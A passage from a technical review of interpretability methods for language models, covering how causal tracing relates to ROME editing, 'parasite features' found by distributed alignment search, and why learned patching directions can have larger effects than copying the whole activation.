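However, the patch acts at one token, while an edit to the weights acts at every token. To check whether this matters, Makelov and colleagues converted the patches for their 40 pairs into weight edits. The two methods had nearly the same logit differences and success rates.

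This derivation would work for any change to the layer's output at that token, including one made by copying the whole activation, so it doesn't depend on v being illusory. A rank-one edit can make a layer produce any chosen output for a given key, so it can install a new answer wherever some output would lead the later layers to that answer. For this reason alone, a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact. The comparison with ROME adds a more specific mechanism, in which the edit makes the layer respond to variation it used to ignore.

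### Where tracing points and where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already found that edits succeed in layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact. They tested 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the answer's probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then edited the same fact with ROME at nine layers and compared the two results.

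At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. A regression on the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These results are evidence against the idea that an edit has to replace a stored fact, since edits should then have worked best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

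Tracing can add little to predictions of the rewrite score, because ROME's average was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Scores on paraphrased prompts depend much less on the layer, which explains only 27.9% of their variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, so tracing predicts editing success poorly even on a measure further from its maximum.

Hase and colleagues also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the true answer despite noise added to the subject. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance in rewrite scores. That maximum came from the task with noise, which most resembles tracing.

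Meng and colleagues averaged both tracing effects and edit success over many facts, so these results don't contradict the match they found. Middle layers can be good places to edit on average even if tracing an individual fact gives no information about where to edit it.

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in other layers. They wrote, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Makelov and colleagues suggest that their equivalence explains how this could happen, since a rank-one edit can activate a dormant pathway through an MLP layer whether or not that layer stores the fact.

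They don't regard this as a fault in ROME. Activating a dormant pathway is a problem for a patch that is meant to reveal how the model already works, but an edit is meant to change the model. Someone who only wants the answer "Rome" can use any layer where the edit works without too many side effects. But the edit's success doesn't show that this layer stored "Paris".

### Localisation and editing since 2023

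Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar gap for truthfulness. They began with an earlier method that selects the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. That method's simple edit, which shifts activations by a fixed vector, worked much better on the selected heads than on random ones.

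Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find at each set of heads. Each edit was also a rank-one change to a weight matrix, which adds a vector to the layer's output with a strength that depends on the input. With these stronger edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected set, and the selected set did about as well as an edit across all the heads. They also tested 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the edit across all heads, although none was especially good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

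Location still matters somewhat, since most of the 24 single heads did not do as well. But the selected heads had an advantage in the first test largely because the edit was weak. A comparison with random locations is therefore more informative when the researcher optimises the edit at every location.

Some of the mismatch between tracing and editing may also come from tracing itself. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) presents a tool for exploring fact editing, in which causal tracing places the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. If rewording a prompt can move the result by eight layers, tracing is a noisy measure of where a model stores a fact, and we should expect it to predict edit success poorly. Hase and colleagues also found poor prediction when they located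 facts by setting activations to zero, so the problem isn't confined to tracing. But their result doesn't rule out that a better localisation method would help with editing.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Tracing and editing both favoured early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo used tracing only to narrow the search and chose the layers by testing edits directly.

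Finer localisation may be more useful for limiting side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that selects individual neurons to edit. On one dataset, among the compared methods that locate a fact before editing it, this one had the best edit success and was the best at leaving other facts unchanged. Earlier methods based on causal tracing often disturbed similar but unrelated facts. These results are a good reason to choose neurons carefully, but they are not direct evidence that the chosen neurons stored the original fact.

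### The objection to single pairs

Makelov and colleagues trained each fact direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design, for two related reasons.

Wu and colleagues first object to the hypothesis being tested. For a single pair, the causal model can be as simple as "return the source's answer", so any patch that produces "Rome" agrees with it perfectly. They suspect that many directions could achieve this, and they don't consider the resulting "seemingly perfect" score a meaningful explanation of how the model recalls facts.

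The second objection is that the directions probably overfit. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on others. A direction fitted to the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum would probably fail on other landmarks, but the experiment did not test this.

Both objections seem right, and they limit what the experiment can show about DAS. To claim that a layer stores the locations of landmarks, a researcher would have to train a subspace on some landmarks and show that it also works on new ones. That subspace would probably need several dimensions, because there are many possible cities. The factual recall experiment gives no evidence that an illusory subspace would pass this test. The name-position experiment is stronger here, because its MLP direction also worked on new names and a new template.

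The objections are much weaker against the narrower claim that a successful patch on one fact is not evidence that the layer stores it. If many directions can produce "Rome", as Wu and colleagues suspect, then finding one reveals little about where the model stores the fact. Although Wu and colleagues reach this conclusion by criticising the experiment, it is close to the warning that Makelov and colleagues intended.

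The link to model editing is unaffected. Converting a patch to an edit relies on an algebraic identity that holds for any direction and any pair of activations. Converting an edit to a direction doesn't use DAS, because it starts from ROME's vectors a and b. ROME also changes one fact at a time, so a single fact is the right unit for this comparison.

Testing on other facts would still be useful, because the rewrite score measures only whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether other facts that should change with the edit did change. Models edited with ROME and with its one-direction counterpart could therefore give the same location for the Eiffel Tower but different answers about which river runs past it.

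## Features assembled from two unrelated directions

Makelov and colleagues built their illusory directions partly from activity that the next weight matrix maps to zero. They therefore recommended searching the residual stream, where later components together read almost everything. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that searching the residual stream can also produce an illusory direction, by combining two directions that the model may need for other purposes. They call the result a *parasite feature*.

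### A gender neuron that affects nothing

The thought experiment begins with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". A direction in one of its layers controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The experiment then adds a neuron to that layer. Its value is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input.

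The subject's gender doesn't affect the verb's number in this model. But if we patch from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" along the direction halfway between the new neuron and the number direction, the model becomes more likely to predict "are". A researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that the model gives feminine subjects plural verbs.

This example has the same structure as the three-unit network, with gender as the disconnected half. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also point out that real models contain gender directions that do affect the output. A model needs one to choose between "he" and "she", and a search can still link it to verb number.

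### Reading along one direction and writing along another

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, gender and number, and the model uses a plural verb when the number coordinate is above 0. "Man" is at (−1, −1), "woman" at (1, −1) and "women" at (1, 1). Patching from "woman" into "man" along (1, 1)/√2 adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary between singular and plural. No other single direction moves the number coordinate further, because a patch along one direction can change it by at most half the difference in gender.

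The function that converts an activation into the coordinates to be swapped is called an *alignment map*. DAS normally uses a rotation, whose coordinates are perpendicular, but the map can be more flexible. For instance, it could use the coordinates "gender" and "number minus gender", which put "man" at (−1, 0) and "woman" at (1, −2). Copying only the first coordinate from "woman" to "man" gives (1, 0), which converts back to a gender of 1 and a number of 1. Because the patch raised gender by 2 while holding "number minus gender" fixed, number also rose by 2.

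The patched state is the one this model computes for "women", so nothing about it looks unnatural.

For any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the activation according to

act_patched = act_base + (r·Δ) w, where r·w = 1

The patch measures the difference Δ between source and base along r and writes it along w. In the example, r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). With a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector v, which gives the ordinary patching rule.

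### What the theorem assumes

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call a direction *discriminative* if activations from one class of input all lie above δ_disc along it and those from another class all lie below −δ_disc. Such a direction need not affect the model's output. Along a *steering direction*, activations above δ_steer make the model behave in one way, such as favouring plural verbs, and activations below −δ_steer make it behave in the opposite way. The two classes need not differ along a steering direction.

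Their theorem assumes that a steering direction s and a discriminative direction d exist, that they are not parallel, and that inputs of the same class lie close enough together along d compared with the distance between the classes. Under these assumptions, some invertible linear map makes the network pass the interchange test for the algorithm "determine the class, then behave accordingly".

The proof constructs the map. When d and s are perpendicular, it uses r = d and w = d + λs, so the patch moves the activation along s by λ(d·Δ). The number λ has to meet two demands:

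- Inputs from different classes are more than 2δ_disc apart along d. The patch must carry even the most distant base state past the threshold, so λ × 2δ_disc must be at least ε_max + δ_steer, where ε_max is the furthest that any normal state lies along s.
- Inputs from the same class differ by at most ε_spread along d. Their patches must not cross a threshold, so λ × ε_spread must be less than ε_gap, the smallest distance from a normal state to a threshold.

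A suitable λ exists if ε_gap/ε_spread is greater than (ε_max + δ_steer)/(2δ_disc), which is the precise form of the third assumption. For example, suppose the classes are at least 2 apart along d, with a spread of 0.5 within each, and normal states lie between −1 and 1 along s, with thresholds at −4 and 4. Then λ must be at least 2.5 to meet the first demand and below 6 to meet the second, so λ = 3 works.

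The proof also needs two conditions missing from the stated assumptions. First, the network must already give the algorithm's answer on unpatched inputs, because a patch between inputs of the same class does not change the output. Second, if a normal state lies between the two thresholds, small movements there must not change the output. The definition of a steering direction does not guarantee this second condition.

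The theorem is most worrying when normal states lie between the thresholds, where s does not affect the answer, because only then can the link be clearly spurious. If the network gave the right answers and every normal state lay beyond a threshold, s itself would separate the classes, and the network might well be using it for the task.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions. A rotation can't amplify, so the separation along d has to be large enough by itself: δ_disc must exceed ε_max + δ_steer. In the example above, the classes would have to be more than 10 apart instead of 2. (The published proof patches along the difference d − s, which moves the activation the wrong way along s. Using d + s corrects this under the same assumptions.)

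### Making gender control the verb

The first experiment tests the gender rule in Pythia-1b, which handles both gender and number agreement correctly. Every sentence has a singular subject, but under the invented rule, masculine subjects take a singular verb and feminine subjects take a plural one. The researchers trained patches in the residual stream at the subject's last token, using 400 sentence pairs, and tested them on 50 new pairs.

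The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this task, because the unpatched model correctly continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", which already breaks the invented rule. For pairs with the same gender, the researchers therefore trained the patch to leave the odds unchanged. The experiment tests whether changing gender can change grammatical number.

They compared ordinary DAS, using a single direction, with a slightly more flexible alignment map. The flexible map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. The intervention swaps only the first of the two transformed coordinates.

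This adds few parameters, but they are enough for the theorem's construction, because r and w both lie in the plane of d and s. For example, stretching that plane by a factor of 9 along one diagonal puts r and w 77 degrees apart. The patch then moves the activation 4.6 times as far as the difference it measures.

The flexible map gave gender strong control over the verb in many layers of Pythia-1b, and rotations had a weaker but noticeable effect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison in two other models, measuring how much a patch shifts the log odds towards the verb the rule requires.

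| Model | Best layer, rotation | Best layer, flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

In GPT-2 Medium, ordinary DAS multiplied the odds by about 13 and outperformed the flexible map in 20 of the 24 layers. Every rotation is a flexible map, so the flexible map's lower scores must come from training or poorer generalisation. Rotations are therefore not safe in practice, even if they often do less damage. This also makes it more plausible that DAS joined two unrelated directions in the "dog" and "give" control task.

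A similar experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." The researchers trained a patch to make the model call reviews of entertainment positive and reviews of food negative, regardless of the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swapping the topic made the target label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label. Swapping between two nouns of the same topic also changed this ratio, by a factor of roughly four, so the patch transferred more than the topic.

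### A carry that Llama may not use

These rules are implausible as explanations of a language model. The second main experiment concerns a more plausible hypothesis, that a model adds two-digit numbers the way people learn to at school, by carrying a one when the last digits sum to more than 9.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for the carry variable in two-digit addition as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Copying this variable from a run on 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into a run on 27 + 64, which does, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations achieved an interchange accuracy of 54% on average across layers and 65% in the best layer. In Gemma-2, the results were at chance. They suggested that the models might have no carry variable, or might represent it non-linearly.

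Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained their flexible map on 34,400 pairs of sums at the last token of the prompt and tested it on 1,000 new ones. It succeeded where rotations had failed, most clearly in layer 20. This does not by itself show that Llama carries the one and that a rotation was slightly too simple to find it.

To check, they placed points evenly across the plane formed by the map's first two coordinates, moved a randomly chosen test prompt's activation to each point, and recorded how the answer changed. Prompts with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other, rising by 10 towards one end and falling by 10 towards the opposite end. The normal prompts all lay between these ends, in a region where moving their activations did not change the answer. The gender experiment gave the same pattern, with singular and plural verbs in place of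 −10 and +10.

As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b, and it shifted the log odds by 4.3. In this case, the singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, and the input and output directions were not perpendicular.

The right angle is weaker evidence than the positions of the normal prompts, which already lie in the matching output regions. A linear map can change angles, so two directions may be perpendicular in the map's coordinates but not in the original activations. Whether the prompts lie in those regions does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Their positions also suggest that patching the whole plane should leave the answer unchanged, since copying both coordinates would move a prompt with a carry to where a prompt without one normally lies. Similarly, the illusory effect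 in the three-unit network vanished when the patch copied both halves.

The researchers also deleted the plane from the layer-20 activation. Llama's accuracy on the sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is slightly larger than expected from deleting a random plane, but it is tiny. The last digits produce a carry in about 45% of random two-digit sums, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should make far more mistakes.

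Other components could compensate for the ablation, as the backup heads did in the name circuit. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and call the ablation strong evidence, not proof. Moving prompts within the plane might also have no effect because Llama stores a second copy of the carry elsewhere. Both tests make it unlikely that Llama depends on this plane alone, but the plane could still play a redundant role.

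The most convincing check used the same carry to change the answer by other amounts. The researchers kept the setup but trained maps to add or subtract n instead of 10, for every n from 1 to 9, and each map was at least 96.6% accurate. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 because of a carry, but the search could produce this change almost perfectly. Its success at 10 is therefore very little evidence that the model carries the one. Llama may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a non-linear form, but we can't determine that from this search.

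### How much wider than the 2023 illusion?

Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case of parasite features. Parasite features are more general mainly because their discriminative half does not have to be disconnected. For example, a model can use the gender direction to choose pronouns, so removing the nullspace part of a patch would leave this half intact.

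This also changes the argument with Wu and colleagues, who defended patches that use a nullspace. The objection to a parasite feature is that it combines two variables that are separate in the model, whether or not later layers ignore one of them.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues contrast their steering directions, which can be active on ordinary text, with the dormant directions defined in 2023. The two kinds are closer than they first appear, because the 2023 definition depends on the set of inputs. Every subject in the gender experiment is singular, so we expect the number direction to be nearly constant on those sentences, and thus dormant, even though it is active on sentences about "women". The new work adds that a direction dormant for one task can be active and important in another.

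A patched activation can therefore fall in a region of activation space that the model normally reaches only on other inputs, as in the "women" example. This makes a parasite feature harder to recognise by looking for unusual activations than a patch that causes what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls harmful divergence.

No one knows how often researchers have mistaken such features for real ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues expect the necessary geometry to be common, and they easily built several examples, which supports this. However, only one of their parasite features, the carry, matches a hypothesis researchers had seriously proposed.

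### When are two directions unrelated?

The definition of a parasite feature requires d and s to be "causally independent", a term that Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave partly informal. They think either of two conditions should usually be enough. One is that the directions concern unrelated features of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that they do not interact in the model, meaning that movement along d does not shift the boundary at which s changes the output.

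The first condition works well for invented rules such as gender agreement in English verbs, which we know in advance doesn't exist. It doesn't help with the carry, which does affect the tens digit in correct addition. Most serious hypotheses will be like the carry, since researchers usually look for variables that would make sense of the task. Testing these hypotheses requires evidence from inside the model.

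That evidence is harder to interpret. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that two directions might interact when a researcher moves along one of them, while other mechanisms cancel the interaction in normal use. They add that a model might process two related features separately. So neither condition is necessary for independence, and the second is hard to establish for every input on which the model might use the directions.

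The sweep suggests that the normal difference between sums with and without a carry does not change the answer through the proposed subspace. This is enough to reject the plane as an explanation of how Llama normally adds, though it leaves open what independence means in general.

### Maps that can fit anything

The flexible map is only a small step beyond a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues, whose work on untrained models appeared earlier, had already studied the extreme case in which the alignment map can be any reversible function. Their theorem that some such map will fit any network to any algorithm rests on five assumptions:

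1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always give different hidden states.
3. At every layer, some hidden state produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Each hidden state identifies its input, so the map has enough information to determine the algorithm's answer after a swap. Some hidden state produces that answer, and the map can convert the swapped coordinates into that state. This works even if the network doesn't compute the algorithm's intermediate variables.

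The experiments also covered cases where the fifth assumption does not hold. Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters fail to learn indirect object identification, yet non-linear maps could align them with an algorithm for it. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave almost perfect accuracy throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

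More flexible maps also erased differences between layers. In the hierarchical equality network, non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer, including the third, where rotations did poorly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but unrestricted maps can find variables that the network does not use. There is no agreed principle for choosing how flexible the maps should be.

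Testing a map on new data can help detect memorisation, but it does not catch parasite features. The non-linear maps for indirect object identification failed when the training and test sentences used different names, which suggests that they had memorised details of the training names. The sentiment patch, however, worked on new nouns and adjectives, and the carry patch worked on new sums, because both halves of each parasite feature generalise.

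Restricting the map to be linear is another common safeguard. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a study of how language models select which context in a discourse to read from, cites this as one reason its DAS results avoid the dilemma. It also reports only the margin by which a learned subspace beats random ones and other simple baselines. The parasite results weaken both defences, because a linear search can find a spurious combination that a random subspace would almost never contain. The study's further predictions provide better evidence, including the prediction that a subspace learned for one type of context also works for others. This would still not rule out a parasite feature if both of its directions were shared across the contexts.

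Several explanations can also pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrates this in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on exclusive or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Two different algorithms each had perfect interchange accuracy at several places in the network. The study searched groups of neurons without any learned rotation, so this ambiguity can arise even without flexible maps. Finding only one map that passes would not settle the matter either, since that map could still be a parasite.

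### An "arithmetic truth" subspace

In parasite features, the fault lies in the route from input to output. A researcher can also find a subspace that the model does use but misidentify what it represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, describes an example in which three instruction-tuned language models judged whether a piece of arithmetic was correct. DAS found a subspace in the models that seemed to represent arithmetic truth, because it could steer wrong judgements towards right ones.

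The researchers then trained two probes on the subspace. On new examples, one probe recovered the model's own prediction perfectly, while the other did no better than chance at determining whether the arithmetic was correct. The subspace therefore encoded the model's prediction. A patch could correct a mistake by replacing "incorrect" with "correct", or the reverse, even if the subspace contained no information about the sum.

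A probe that can read the model's verdict can recover the truth as often as the model is right. Since the probe recovered the truth only at chance, the model must have been right on only about half of these examples, assuming equal numbers of true and false statements. The result rules out a separate, readable record of the truth in this subspace, but it doesn't show whether the verdict would follow the truth on sums that the model judges well.

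Training on correct answers alone would make such confusion hard to avoid, because the model's verdict then always matches the truth. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses this kind of training to find a subspace for judging computer code, but interprets the result cautiously. It tests whether the subspace controls the model's "yes" or "no", and treats the accuracy of that answer as a separate question. Mueller and colleagues also excluded every example that the model got wrong. To distinguish a record of the truth from a record of the verdict, researchers need examples where the two differ.

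The truth may still be present elsewhere in the model. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the correct result of a sum from hidden states even when the model gave a wrong answer. On a balanced dataset, they could also predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model's answer would be right. In the workshop paper, asking the models to reason step by step corrected their judgements without using the "truth" subspace.

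## Learned directions that outdo copying the whole state

In GPT-2 Small, patching Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction shifted the odds between the two names further than copying the whole residual stream did (an FLDD of 140.7% against 123.6%). This is puzzling because the whole stream contains the direction. DAS also typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole state on CausalGym, a set of grammatical tasks by Arora and colleagues, even though they call whole-state copying "a significantly more expressive intervention than any methods we tested".

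Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, argue that when a learned direction has a larger effect than copying the whole state, most of the excess comes from the training objective, so a larger effect is not in itself stronger evidence. Another explanation is that a good direction isolates the concept from interfering material in the rest of the state, which would make a larger effect a sign of a better direction.

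### A reference that involves no training

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare each learned direction with whole-state patching at the same site. Copying a whole activation involves no training, so a training objective cannot have inflated its effect. They measure each effect as the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's, and express it in units of the *total effect*, T, which is the change from running the model on the source input instead of the base input.

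At some sites, whole-state patching has an effect of exactly T. One is the *final state*, the last layer's output at the last token. Only a normalisation and the conversion to logits come after it, so the patched model gives the same answer as it does on the source input. Copying one layer's states at every token position has the same result. At these sites, a direction with an effect above T makes the model favour the source's answer more strongly than the source input does.

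Suppose a model favors "great" over "terrible" after a positive review by the same log odds as it favors "terrible" over "great" after a negative one. T is the change in log odds between the two. A patch with an effect of 3T, applied after the positive review, would make the log odds for "terrible" five times as large as they are after the negative review.

Researchers have to measure the effect of patching the whole state at a single token in a middle layer. It is often below T, because the other tokens still carry information from the base input, but it can also be above T. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at the adjective and verb of a movie review moved the log odds by up to 122% of T. A mixture of two runs can therefore have a larger effect than either input would suggest, even without any training.

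### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ again be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the state. If the response is roughly linear, moving the state by u changes the log odds by w·u. Patching along a unit vector d moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

e(d) ≈ (d·Δ)(d·w)

Now take a full set of perpendicular unit vectors d₁, …, dₙ. The movements along them add up to Δ, and so their effects add up to the effect of copying the whole state:

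e(d₁) + … + e(dₙ) ≈ w·Δ

Copying one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole state only if copying the other directions together pushes the answer back. A two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz shows that this can happen without any interfering material, although it seems to support that idea.

Suppose the input changes only the first coordinate, with Δ = (1, 0), and the output responds equally to both coordinates, with w = (1, 1). The best single direction lies halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5 degrees to each.

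| What the patch copies | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of the variable: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Halfway direction: (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Its perpendicular: (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway patch raises the second coordinate by 0.354, although the input never changes that coordinate. The perpendicular patch has a negative effect only because it cancels this increase. Nothing in the network counteracts the variable, and the direction with the larger effect matches the variable less well than (1, 0) does.

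If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on the only coordinate that changes. The halfway direction is now (1, 1)/√2. Patching along it moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion from 2023, with the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant.

The two examples differ only in the angle θ between Δ and w. For one pair of inputs, the largest possible effect is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|), the same expression that an earlier section derived for an MLP layer. Dividing it by the whole-state effect, w·Δ = |w||Δ| cos θ, gives

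largest effect / whole-state effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.21 at 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. It grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees, where the whole-state effect disappears.

Two directions with very high cosine similarity can differ greatly in effect, with one having nearly twice the effect of the other. At θ = 80 degrees, a direction 10 degrees away from Δ has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to Δ but 1.94 times the whole-state effect.

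The same formula applies to the three-unit network. Its hidden state changes along (1, 0, 1) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so θ is about 72 degrees and the largest ratio is 2.08. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the best direction would raise the output to about 9.3. The illusory direction gives 5, the same as copying the whole state. A direction can therefore be illusory without having a larger effect than copying the whole state, because whether it is illusory depends on how it produces its effect.

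### One direction for many pairs

In practice, one direction has to work for many pairs of inputs. Its mean effect is then dᵀMd, where M is the average over pairs of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ). The largest mean effect any unit vector d can have is M's largest eigenvalue. The mean effect of copying the whole state is M's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. If all pairs share nearly the same gradient direction, or all change the state along the same line, the angle formula also applies to the averages.

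If the pairs don't share a direction, patching the best single direction may have a smaller mean effect than copying the whole state. Suppose that w and Δ are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair, but patching any one direction has a mean effect of ½. The algebra allows a single direction to outdo copying the whole state but doesn't require it, so this needs to be checked in each model and task.

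### Changing only the training objective

The network and the inputs determine the range of effects that directions can have, and the objective determines where in this range a search stops. Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective *effect-seeking* if it keeps improving as the effect grows. The logit difference that Makelov and colleagues used is one example. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, behaves much like one because the loss keeps falling even after the patched model becomes more confident than it is on the source input. A *target-aimed* objective, such as the squared distance from T, is lowest at a chosen effect. Probes and differences of means are found without measuring the patch's effect.

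To test this account, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the final state, where whole-state patching gives exactly T. They used 90 tasks from six published sources, including CausalGym, sentiment templates, factual prompts and the name task from the GPT-2 circuit study. They tested 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. After excluding task-model combinations with too few test pairs or no clear total effect, they had 1,168 cases. In each case, the searches started from the same random directions and differed only in their loss.

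| Choice of direction | Effect at the final state |
|---|---|
| DAS with cross-entropy | per-model medians of 1.64 to 3.00 T |
| DAS with a squared error aimed at T | a median of 3% away from T |
| DAS trained to match the source run's whole prediction | per-model medians of 0.91 to 1.06 T |
| Average gradient of the log odds, with no search | a median of 1.00 T |

The last row covers only tasks with two fixed answers. Cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases. Changing only the loss removed most of the excess, so the excess can't be a fixed property of the place where the researchers searched.

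The angle formula also passed a demanding test. In tasks with two fixed answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change in the state was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a largest effect of about 3.3 T. Tanyel and Ayvaz computed the angle from the training pairs before training any direction. It predicted the largest effect they could find to within a median of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. (They left out Gemma-2-9B, which passes its logits through a nonlinear cap that makes the linear approximation less accurate.)

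### Other explanations for the excess

A direction could legitimately have a larger effect than copying the whole state if it left out another change in the input that pushed the answer the other way. This is possible in CausalGym's agreement pairs, which can change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs from the same material that changed only the number. The per-model medians for cross-entropy were 1.20 to 2.14 T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 T on the original pairs. Changing only the noun moved the answer by 0.00 T on average, so it could not have been offsetting the effect of the number change.

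Overfitting doesn't explain the excess either. On name sentences with templates absent from training, cross-entropy exceeded T in all 13 models tested. Testing on held-out data removes effects specific to the training examples, but not an extra push that is the same for every example. Parasite features likewise still worked on new nouns and sums.

The excess shrank when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions on one set of grammatical constructions and tested them on another. The median effect was then only 0.45 T.

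Some of the cases without an excess also fit the theory. In one group of grammatical tasks, the base's answer was always "ever", to which the models gave a probability of around 0.5%. Lowering the probability of a word that is already so unlikely barely reduces the cross-entropy, so the search left much of the possible effect unused. In the name task with twenty names, the pairs contrast many different answers and share no single gradient direction. In every model, the best single direction stayed below T, but 16-dimensional subspaces exceeded it.

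Interchange accuracy can also reveal an excess. At the final state, whole-state patching has the same accuracy as the model itself on the source inputs. DAS with cross-entropy had significantly higher accuracy in 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect exceeded T. In these cases, the patch corrected mistakes that the model makes on the source inputs, which it could not do by faithfully copying what the model had computed there. In another 317 cases, both accuracies were perfect, so comparing them could not reveal an excess.

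### Excess effects inside the network

Most searches take place in earlier layers, so Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at every second layer of six small models (124 million to one billion parameters). They used 78 tasks and patched at the end of each word or phrase in the sentence.

One prompt was "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", paired with a version containing negative words. In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at "cherished" moved the answer by 0.09 T, while copying only along a direction trained at the same place moved it by 0.86 T. A map of DAS effects would make this word look important in layer 10, even though most of the information the model uses from it has already moved to other positions.

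DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input reached. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T.

Whole-state patching at one word can understate that word's role, for instance if the model's output changes only when two words change at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also copied each site together with one other part of the sentence, measured how much the site added, and kept whichever result was higher on the training pairs. Even so, DAS had a significant effect at 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. These sites resemble the layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 Small, where patching one direction had a large effect and patching the whole activation did not.

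The median effect at these 4,300 sites was 0.04 T, and nine in ten were below 0.43 T. Significant effects are easy to find there but usually small. A researcher who searches many sites and reports the strongest effect can still end up with one of the large ones.

The researchers also changed the target inside the network. Training with a squared error aimed at T produced effects a median of 0.09 T above the whole-state effect, close to the 0.11 T for cross-entropy. When they aimed the squared error at each site's whole-state effect instead, the result was close to that effect, as expected. The untrained directions are more informative, because they show that tilting the difference of means towards the gradient is enough to create the excess, and training a direction to produce the effect finds this tilt. Summed over sites, the difference of means had 0.88 times the whole-state effect and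 the average gradient had 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times.

### How a patch can redirect attention

When the final state is patched, only a normalisation and the output weights come after the patch. A patch in an earlier layer can also change which tokens later attention heads take information from.

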